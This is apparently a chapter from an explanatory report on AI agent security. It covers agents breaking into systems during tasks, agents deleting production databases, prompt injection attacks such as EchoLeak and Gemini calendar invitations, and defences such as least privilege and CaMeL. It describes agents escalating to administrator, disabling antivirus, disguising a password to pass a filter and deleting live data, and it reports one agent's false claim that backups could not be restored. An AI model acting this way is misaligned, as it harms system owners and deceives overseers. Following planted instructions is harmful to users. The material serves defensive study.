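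The agents in Transluce's records were trying to get publicly available data. Khaama Press notes that some of them worked around protections against automated visitors. This suggests that a common obstacle to ordinary tasks is a site that refuses programs but would let a person open the same page in a browser. The agent may treat the refusal as a technical fault to work around, when the site's owner intended it as a rule.

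Agents can use an outsider's system as a resource without attacking it. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes agents on a web research benchmark that discovered they could edit public wikis and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages there to help one another with the questions. Nolan reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) that one of the sites was German. Public wikis let visitors edit their pages, so the agents had technical permission, but the owners are unlikely to have intended their sites to carry messages between agents working on OpenAI's benchmark.

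The tasks in these cases were more ordinary than the settings. The agents in the wiki case were taking a test, and OpenAI itself had given the Medicare agent its task. None of these accounts identifies a customer whose request for statistics led to an intrusion.

### Irregular's simulated office

Irregular, the contractor behind the test environments in the previous section, had studied this kind of behaviour in an office setting before most of these incidents. For *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, it built a network for an invented company and gave office jobs there to agents based on publicly available models. It told them in their standing instructions that the work was urgent and that they should not give up, but did not mention security or hacking.

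In one scenario, a user made a harmless request to find out when the chief executive would step down and who would take over. This information was only in an unpublished report on the company's internal wiki. A lead agent gave the job to an analyst agent, which replied that only administrators could open the report. The lead agent had instructions not to take no for an answer, so it sent the analyst back with increasingly urgent demands, including an invented claim that the board was furious. The analyst then looked up the wiki's source code, found a weakness, made itself an administrator and delivered the information.

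This is a small version of what happened on OpenAI's message board. An agent was ready to stop after meeting an obstacle, but carried on because another agent pressed it to. No outsider planted an instruction in either case. The analyst's first response was right, but the system around it treated that response as a failure.

The other two scenarios started with a malicious user, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary work, although the agents devised the ways around the protections themselves. In one, the user asked an agent on a backup server to download a file that contained malware, and the antivirus program blocked it. The agent usually refused to go further, but in the run that Irregular describes, it found an administrator's password in an unrelated script, switched off the antivirus program and completed the download. In the other, the user wanted a social media post containing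 a password. A filter blocked the post, and in some runs the two agents writing and reviewing it disguised the password until the filter let it through.

Irregular shows that such behaviour is possible with ordinary tools and production models, but gives little idea of how common it is. It does not name the models or publish the number of runs, and it says that the agents refused most of the time in the password scenario. It lists several contributing factors, including urgent instructions, unrestricted command-line access and error messages that draw attention to security. But it reports no comparison runs without them, so the effect of each factor is a plausible guess.

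The environment also made intrusion easier than it should have been. The invented company's wiki relied on a secret printed in the wiki's published source code, and its backup server kept an administrator's password in a readable file, which Irregular itself calls a common bad practice. These flaws make it hard to accept Irregular's claim that the company did everything right by conventional standards. The experiments are more convincing as evidence that agents can break into a typical office, where such mistakes are common, than as evidence that good security fails against them.

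Irregular mentions two cases outside its laboratory. In February 2026, a coding agent that was trying to stop a web server ran into a password prompt and found another way to get full administrator rights. The source for this case is a user's Reddit post. In the other case, described in an Anthropic document, a model collected login tokens from its environment, including one it knew belonged to someone else. Both cases fit the pattern, but they don't show how often agents do this in ordinary use.

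### Tests and ordinary work compared

In both the hacking tests and the research tasks, agents met an obstacle and had no acceptable way to fail. An ExploitGym agent could gain nothing by showing that its task was impossible, and Irregular's analyst agent got an angry reply when it reported that it had no access. Agents in both settings took over whatever was useful, including a cloud customer's application and a web archive, regardless of who owned it.

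Some ExploitGym tasks had no legitimate solution, so an agent that didn't give up could only try illegitimate ones. The data on the North American government sites, however, was public, so there was probably a legitimate way to get it. The agent could have asked a person to download the file or looked for an official way to request it. A working way to give up would help in both situations, but an agent doing research also needs a way to hand a person the steps that only the person is allowed to take.

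The agents in the tests had also been instructed to attack a program, with the usual filters off, so they only had to change the target to break into another system. An agent gathering statistics would have to switch from research to hacking. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software can reduce its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. ExploitGym is a hacking benchmark, so the figure may not carry over to research tasks.

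Most of the attempts on government sites were shallow compared with the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents may have had less time, less help from one another or less reason to persist, but it is hard to tell without their transcripts. The Medicare case shows that a single research task can lead to a real intrusion. A low rate of intrusions is only partly reassuring. If agents carry out a hundred times as many research tasks as hacking tests, a rate a hundred times lower produces just as many intrusions, and there is no reason to expect anyone to be watching the research runs for an attack.

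## Permissions that reach further than the task

An agent with a valid credential can do serious damage without breaking in. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live (production) database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations and payments. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent sent one request with a valid key, and the hosting company's server carried it out, as it would have for anyone with that key. PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation in the account.

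### Least privilege

The standard rule against such mismatches is that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called this *least privilege* in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason for it was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. A program without permission to delete files can't delete one by mistake. The rule also gives privileged programs fewer ways to affect one another, so the reach graph has fewer arrows.

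An administrator who follows this rule needs to know what an agent's task requires, but doesn't need to predict how the agent might misbehave. Knowing what the task requires is harder for an agent than for a payroll program, which performs the same operations every month, because an agent chooses its steps during the run. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes among its open questions how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions when it is deployed.

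A permission can be too wide in the operations it allows, the systems it covers or how long it lasts. Suppose a hosting account offers 20 kinds of operation on 10 services, each of which has a test version and a live version. A key to the whole account allows 20 × 10 × 2 = 400 combinations. Limiting the key to one live service leaves 20, including deleting that service's data. Limiting it instead to adding and removing domains, on any service, leaves 2 × 10 × 2 = 40. This second key allows twice as many combinations but is much safer, because none of them deletes data. Applying both limits leaves only two combinations.

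### Hardy's confused deputy

Even a program that needs all its permissions can use one of them for the wrong purpose. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, published in 1988, gave the classic example, which he called a nearly true story. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Any user could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output.
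2. Staff wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they had the compiler write these to a file in SYSX. To make this work, they gave the compiler a licence to write to files in that directory.
3. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.
4. A user learned of this file and gave its name to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
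5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed it, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the licence from Tymshare. It needed the user's authority to write the debugging output and the licence to write the statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until staff added the licence.

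Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two, and the repair did not cover permissions for things other than files.

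Hardy's preferred solution was the *capability*, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object named on it. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a ticket for BILL could not make the compiler write to that file, because the compiler would have no ticket for it either.

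Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that tickets, or capabilities, are fundamentally different from lists of permissions. A program that holds tickets for two files can still use the wrong one.

In the PocketOS deletion, as in Hardy's case, the target and the permission were specified separately. The server used an identification number to find the storage to delete and a key to check that the request was allowed. The key was not tied to that storage or to the work on domains. If the agent had held only a ticket for the test storage, its request to delete the live data would have failed. No outsider was involved here, but attackers who plant text for an agent to read also look for a deputy of this kind.

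### Three deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out an AI agent from Replit, a platform where people build applications by describing them. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, and according to SaaStr he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

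The warnings did not limit what the agent could do. It had direct access to live data during development because development and production shared one database, which SaaStr had not expected. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that a user could restore a whole project with one click. The Stack therefore considered the incident largely overblown. The lasting damage was small, but that was because of the backups, about which the agent had given Lemkin false information.

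The second case, at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is disputed. The Financial Times, as summarised by GeekWire, cited four people familiar with the matter in reporting a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. According to the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, make changes to a system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed a "misconfigured role", meaning wrongly set permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted.

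The two accounts differ more about the blame than about the permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to The Decoder. The newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. A person with this role could have deleted the same environment, as Amazon says, but the tool may have made the deletion more likely. Neither account shows whether an engineer would have chosen to delete it.

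The Financial Times also reported a second AI-related outage. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages in Amazon's retail business. Internal documents had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and CNBC reported that this reference disappeared before the meeting they were prepared for, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. It said its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

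The PocketOS agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane says it was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a credential that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a key that allowed the deletion, and found one in an unrelated file. It assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. The server at Railway, the hosting company, did not require confirmation.

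The most recent backup available to PocketOS was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had customers at their counters but no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it after two days, as Computing reported in *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

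| Case | Intended work | What the permissions also allowed | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Building an application, with changes frozen | Deleting live data | Loss of records on over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | Lemkin recovered the data manually |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Changes to an AWS system | Deleting the whole environment | Interruption of one service in one region | 13 hours, according to the Financial Times |
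| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine task in a test environment | Every operation in the hosting account | Loss of the live database, including three months of bookings that were in no usable backup | Railway recovered the data after two days |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower key. Crane says nobody could limit Railway's keys by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a key to one workspace, project or environment. The PocketOS key had the widest setting, and he concedes that Railway's process for creating keys didn't make the choice obvious.

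Abdelwahab answers Crane on environments and projects but only partly on operations. The ordinary keys he describes limit where the holder may act, while detailed permissions are set through a separate method meant for third-party applications. If the domains belonged to the live service, a key limited to that service would probably still have allowed the deletion, as in the calculation above.

Both the Replit and PocketOS agents later wrote apologies listing the rules they had broken. Crane calls his agent's apology a confession. But a model generates such a text after the event and can be wrong about the cause. The Replit agent's statement about recovery was also wrong. The key's permissions and the server's records are better evidence of what happened.

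### What the remedies cost

Giving each agent its own identity lets a server distinguish the agent from the person it works for. An administrator can then withdraw the agent's access without locking the person out, and the logs show which of them made a change. Booth and colleagues also want to link each agent to a specific user, so that someone remains accountable. The credential that OpenAI's agents shared offered neither advantage.

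The main drawback of giving agents separate accounts is that someone has to create, update and eventually remove each one. An organisation that launches thousands of agents has to automate this, and the program that does so holds a powerful permission of its own. A separate account does not narrow access if the administrator copies the engineer's permissions into it.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from forgotten keys. If the PocketOS key had expired an hour after someone last needed it for a domain, it would not have worked when the agent found it. Railway now offers AI tools a connection that issues short-lived keys, stores none on the user's machine and lets the user choose which projects the agent can access. It also restricts the agent to a fixed set of operations. The agent could still misuse a permitted operation or find an older key in another file, so Abdelwahab's conclusion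 that an agent cannot "go rogue" this way is too strong.

Narrow, short-lived keys cause more refusals, especially when one expires in the middle of a long task. Refusals led the agents in the previous section to look for workarounds, and the PocketOS agent started its search after a credential failed. A narrow key is therefore much less useful if the agent can also reach a broad one. The agent also needs a simple way to ask for more access, and someone to answer its requests.

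A separate test environment lets an agent make mistakes on data that nobody depends on. Replit now gives each published application its own production database, separate from the development one. The two can still differ, because Replit's publishing process transfers changes to tables but not, for example, stored procedures (small programs kept inside the database). An application that worked in testing may therefore behave differently when it goes live. The credentials have to be separate as well as the data. PocketOS already had a test environment, but its key also worked in production.

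Making an operation reversible helps even when every other protection has failed. Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the API the agent used erased them immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups too. A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake before it ends. It also requires extra storage and keeps data for two more days, even if a customer has a legal or private reason to erase it immediately.

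Restoring the data doesn't undo everything that happened in the meantime. The rental firms still had to work through Saturday without their booking records. A sent email or a leaked record can't be recalled at all, so actions that could send or expose information need a check beforehand.

### Human approval

The usual check is to have a person approve an irreversible action before the agent carries it out. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary lists such a rule as a "prescript", which lets a person judge whether access is necessary. After the December outage, Amazon required a second person to review production access.

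Approval is only useful if the agent can't supply it itself. An agent with a command line can type "yes" as easily as a person can, so Crane wants confirmation through a separate channel, such as a text message. Amazon says Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, but this did not prevent the outage. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon staff did not always have a colleague review the tool's output.

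The other weakness is that people get used to approving requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a month, of which one would cause serious harm. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, almost the same as the 100% approved by a reviewer who never reads them. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer is paying attention. A better measure is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer stops, which an organisation could estimate by mixing in test requests that a careful person would refuse. Neither Amazon's statements nor Abdelwahab's post gives either figure.

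The same example shows why it matters which requests go to a person. Reviewing 1,000 requests a month at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours, and half a minute is hardly enough to understand a database change. If only ten are irreversible and only those go to a reviewer, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each and finish in under an hour. But somebody must first sort the requests correctly. The PocketOS agent assumed it was deleting test data, and if a request had described the deletion that way, a reviewer might have approved it. The request therefore has to show what the server will delete, based on the server's records instead of the agent's description.

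### The hospital assistant with fewer permissions

In the hospital example, the first permission to remove is the calendar account's access to the staff directory, which leaves the calendar, the mail server and the outside recipients within reach. The assistant needs these three for its work, so the administrator can't remove them. The administrator can still limit what the assistant does there:

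| System | Old permission | New permission | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Create, change or delete any appointment | Create and move appointments in one clinic, with a 48-hour undo | The assistant books patients at the wrong time |
| Mail server and outside recipients | Send anything to anyone | Send appointment notices to that clinic's patients and staff | A patient receives a wrong notice and stays at home |
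| Staff directory | Log in and change records, through the calendar's account | None | Nothing by this route, unless there is a flaw |
| Building controls | Change door permissions, through the directory | None | Nothing by this route, unless there is a flaw |

The remaining errors could still harm a patient by causing them to miss an urgent appointment. Least privilege can't prevent these errors because the assistant would be using only the permissions its task requires. Cancelling an urgent appointment could require a person's approval, since there should be few enough of these cancellations to check carefully.

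If the calendar does need the directory, perhaps to show doctors' names, the administrator can let it read names and nothing else. The calendar then could not change staff records, so it could not affect the doors. Before making any of these changes, the hospital has to find out what else depends on the old account, or it may cause an outage.

### Standards in late 2026

NIST's work on agent identity is still at an early stage. The draft by Booth and colleagues was open for comment from February to April 2026 and proposes a demonstration project that would lead to a practical guide. The draft received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference session scheduled for November and still describes the project as planned.

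The project would mostly adapt existing standards to agents. It would start with agents inside an organisation, where administrators have more control, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. The first stage would cover Kiro and the hospital assistant, but website operators who want to know whose agent is visiting their site would have to wait for the later work.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), one of the standards under consideration, is a common way to connect AI models to tools and data. It mainly handles authorisation through OAuth, an older standard that many websites use to let one service act for a user on another. Typically, the user logs in and agrees to certain permissions, and the service issues a token that carries them. The agent sends this token with each request, so it never needs the user's password. MCP's rules follow OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft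 when Booth and colleagues wrote.

These rules standardise how an agent obtains and presents a permission, but not how broad that permission should be. A service that offers only full access can still grant it through OAuth, and a hurried user may agree to whatever permissions are on the screen. MCP also doesn't restrict keys that an agent finds outside the protocol, which is how the PocketOS agent got its access.

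The guidance from the six cyber agencies advises against giving agents broad access but leaves each organisation to work out what access a particular agent needs. NIST has not yet answered that question for agents whose actions nobody can fully predict.

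## Outside text that takes control of an agent

With the narrower permissions described above, the hospital assistant can still move appointments and write to patients. An outsider who plants instructions in an email may be able to make it do either. This attack is called prompt injection, and an agent tricked into using its permissions for someone else is called a confused deputy. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for.

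### Why a model mixes up instructions and data

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any text the agent's tools have returned, such as an email or a web page. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, calls this mixture of trusted and untrusted text the "original sin" of language models. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) writes that there is no known reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of its input while safely applying them to the text in another part.

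He took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a field meant for something else, such as a surname. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never executes the surname. A language model receives instructions and other text together, as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give their own instructions priority, but the markers are part of the same sequence, and training only makes the right response more likely.

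Deleting everything that looks like an instruction in outside text would make many agents useless. A programmer may want an agent to install a program by following its manual, and a clerk may want an agent to do what a patient's email asks. The agent has to judge whose instructions to follow and how far, and an attacker can word a text to make the agent judge wrongly.

### From planted text to effect

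Most attacks of this kind go through the same stages:

1. An outsider puts text where the agent will read it, such as an email, a shared document, a web page or a comment in program code.
2. A user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent fetches the planted text while working on it.
3. The surrounding program adds the text to the model's input, next to the user's request.
4. The model treats part of the text as an instruction and produces a command that serves the outsider.
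5. The program executes the command with the agent's credentials, so other systems receive a valid request from a known account.
6. The agent answers the user, often without mentioning what else it did.

EchoLeak was a flaw in the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain that an outsider could use one email to make Copilot collect confidential information from an employee's files and send it to an outside server. The employee did not have to click on anything, only ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

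Three protections failed. A classifier meant to detect injected instructions missed the email, which read like an ordinary business request. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one form of link. The user's software would load content only from approved addresses, but one belonged to a Microsoft service that could contact outside servers. OpenAI's package store was also a permitted service that could connect to outside servers.

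The security company Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in May. The details became public in June. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being used to extract data from a production AI system. However, there was no evidence that anyone had used it against a real victim, so it mainly shows that such thefts were possible.

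Planted text can also have physical effects. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. After a user asked about upcoming events, a calendar invitation could lead the assistant to open the windows or switch on the boiler in the user's home. Other attacks deleted appointments or started a video stream of the user. The researchers attacked only their own accounts.

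An assistant that could read a calendar and operate a boiler connected the two, which are normally separate. Each service a user adds to an assistant can therefore create routes to all the services already there, even if the new service only supplies text.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. They combined the severity of each threat with a likelihood score, which is the average of six factors rated from 0 to 3. For example, an attack scores 3 on four of the factors if it needs only a laptop, no special skill and less than a day's preparation, and can happen at any time. It scores 2 on the other two if it requires the victim's email address and an everyday question to the assistant. The average is 16/6, or about 2.7, which counts as "very likely". The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is, so the 73% doesn't measure how often people are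 attacked.

After receiving the findings in February 2025, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected text. It called the techniques "theoretical" in a statement, although the researchers had carried out and filmed the attacks. The researchers estimated that protections could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

### How often attacks succeed

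The largest early measurement came from a public competition in March and April 2025. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested agents based on 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 60,000 (roughly 3%) made an agent break its rules. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour.

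Participants could talk to the agent directly or plant text in material it would read. They succeeded in 5.7% of direct sessions and 27.1% of those with planted text. A common method was to imitate the markers that identify the developer's instructions. Zou and colleagues found little relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, so developers could not count on more capable models to solve the problem.

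Dziemian, Lin and colleagues later organised a second competition on the same platform with several AI developers and British and American government institutes, and reported it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). It covered only planted text, and an attack generally had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A successful attack makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user gets a normal-looking answer and misses the deadline.

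*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for newer models. It adapts AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, to groups of agents that work together.

| Measured by | Models | Size of test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 22 models, spring 2025 | 1.8 million attempts | 27.1% of sessions with planted text |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models, mostly from 2025 | About 272,000 attempts | From 0.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
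| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, both from 2026 | 949 cases per model | 1.5% for Fable 5 and none for GPT-5.5 |

The tests differ too much for these rates to show a trend. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.5% of attempts in the second competition but in 24.6% of cases in the adapted benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the benchmark's fixed set of attacks and does not prove general resistance. Fable 5 also often refused harmless tasks in this benchmark, so some of its resistance may come from caution in a test it could recognise.

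An attack that rarely works can still succeed if it is repeated often enough. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the participants could see the preceding conversation and the agent's responses, which most real attackers cannot. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks happen.

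Filters that look for malicious text can also miss some of it. Willison considers even a 99% detection rate inadequate for security, because attackers will look for the 1% that gets through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that attackers who adapt to such defences can get past ones for which no successful attacks had previously been reported.

### Which capabilities to keep apart

If nobody can reliably stop an agent from obeying planted text, its designer can still limit the harm that follows. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Copilot met all three in EchoLeak, and removing either its access to private data or its outside connection would have prevented the theft.

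Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta's list is wider than Willison's because it covers damage as well as theft. For example, an agent that opens a window changes something without sending private data anywhere.

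The hospital assistant has all three properties. It needs appointment data, so the hospital has two options. The assistant could draft messages and changes for a clerk to approve, or patients could reply through a form with fixed choices, such as "confirm" and "cancel". With the form, the assistant would never read free text from outside, but patients could no longer explain what they need, which may be why the hospital wanted a language model.

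An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads untrusted text and can post on a public website could spread an attacker's message without access to anything sensitive. Another weakness is that the limit applies only within one session, while an agent may store planted text and read it again later. One group of attacks by Nassi and colleagues planted text in the assistant's long-term memory. A designer would have to treat anything stored during an untrusted session as untrusted in later sessions too.

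### CaMeL: planning without reading

Meta's rule applies to a whole agent. *CaMeL*, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, restricts each piece of data, so one agent can handle private data, read untrusted text and act. It builds on an earlier idea of Willison's and splits the work between two language models. The *planner* receives the user's request but never the outside text, which goes to a *reader* that has no tools.

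Suppose a clerk asks the hospital assistant to find the address in a patient's latest email and send her appointment letter there. The planner writes a short program in a restricted version of Python with three steps: fetch the email, have the reader extract an address from it, and send the letter to that address. An ordinary program called an *interpreter* then runs these steps. The planner fixed the steps before anything opened the email, so planted text can't add a fourth, such as changing another patient's appointment.

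The text can still affect the result of a step. An attacker could trick the reader into returning the attacker's own address, and the assistant would send the letter to the wrong person while following the plan exactly. To prevent this, the interpreter attaches a label to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, the label records where the value came from and who may read it. In the hospital, the labels might be:

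| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's email | An outside sender | Clinic staff |
| Extracted address | An outside sender, because the reader took it from the email | Clinic staff |
| Appointment letter | Hospital records | The patient and clinic staff |

Before each use of a tool, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a small piece of code that looks at the values and their labels and allows or denies the action. The hospital's policy for sending letters could be:

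allow(send) = address is in the patient's record or the clerk approves it

If the extracted address is already in the patient's record, the assistant sends the letter. If the address is new, the assistant checks with the clerk, both when an attacker supplied it and when the patient has changed her email account. The policy depends on where the address came from, so CaMeL does not have to identify which text is malicious.

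### What CaMeL costs

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks in the original evaluation. Later tests with other models and settings confirmed that it stops nearly all attacks, but some found that it reduced usefulness much more than the original evaluation had shown. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of the original CaMeL software. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 but let some attacks through.

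The policies cause part of the loss. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL with its policy checks on completed 18 of 48 tasks with each of two models, because the rules made many of the tasks impossible. Some tasks require what a careful policy forbids, such as sending private information to an address found in an outside message, and can go ahead only if a person approves them.

Planning in advance makes agents complete fewer tasks even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched the policies off and compared five models on a benchmark of professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planners may therefore make CaMeL more practical, though they will not help with tasks that the policies forbid.

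Agents with less strict defences complete more tasks, but more attacks on them succeed. In tests on small models in *CapLite* (2026), 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. Three less strict systems let through between 214 and 676. Under attack, agents using those systems completed about 35% to 41% of tasks, compared with about 29% for agents using CaMeL.

CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent on a typical task. An organisation has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, which is a considerable job for a company with hundreds of tools.

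### What still gets through

A plan often contains a choice, such as cancelling an appointment if the patient's email asks for it and otherwise leaving it alone. Planted text can't add an action to the plan, but it can influence which of the existing actions the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this *branch steering* in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen and has to prepare for many possible situations, so its plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in AgentDojo. The agents retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

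Labels are also less useful for these agents. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but the position of a click on the screen doesn't reveal what the click will do. In one attack by Foerster and colleagues, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The agent's plan already included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's site.

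CaMeL's policies also check one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires every incident ticket to be resolved or passed on before an agent finishes. No single action breaks this rule, so checking actions individually is poorly suited to enforcing it. Their extension checks the whole plan before the agent starts, and sends a plan that could break the rule back to the planner for repair.

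CaMeL's protection can fail altogether when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of agents that each used CaMeL. A lead agent asked one agent to fetch job applicants' details from a database and another to email a summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database reached the lead agent as untrusted data, but the lead agent then put the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the emailing agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

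The remedy is to give agents a second channel, which a single language model lacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues had the lead agent send its instructions separately from any data that came from tools, and the interpreter withheld that data from the next planner. In their adapted benchmark, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and 0% with the two channels. The second channel lowered the success rate on the professional tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average. It works only if every agent in the chain uses it, and an organisation can require that only of its own agents.

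## Harm without a break-in through shared suppliers, traffic and automated markets

An agent can disrupt strangers' work without being hijacked or exceeding its permissions. The hospital assistant did this when its repeated bookings slowed the ambulance dispatcher's calendar. Narrower permissions would not help, since making bookings is the assistant's job. The best measurements of this kind of harm come from ordinary software.

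### One faulty update

Many large organisations run Falcon, a program from the security company CrowdStrike that watches their computers for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released an update for the Windows version at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, and computers that received it began to crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was large for such a small share because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

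The update contained new patterns for Falcon to compare with activity on the computer. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for this type of pattern listed 21 input values, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. For months the mismatch caused no problems because every earlier pattern accepted anything as the 21st value, but one of the new patterns required a specific value. When Falcon tried to check the missing value, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed. Windows crashed too because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

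CrowdStrike had tested this type of pattern, but the test patterns also accepted anything as the 21st value. Another program checked each update before release. Its check relied on Falcon supplying 21 values, the number in the definition, so it approved the update.

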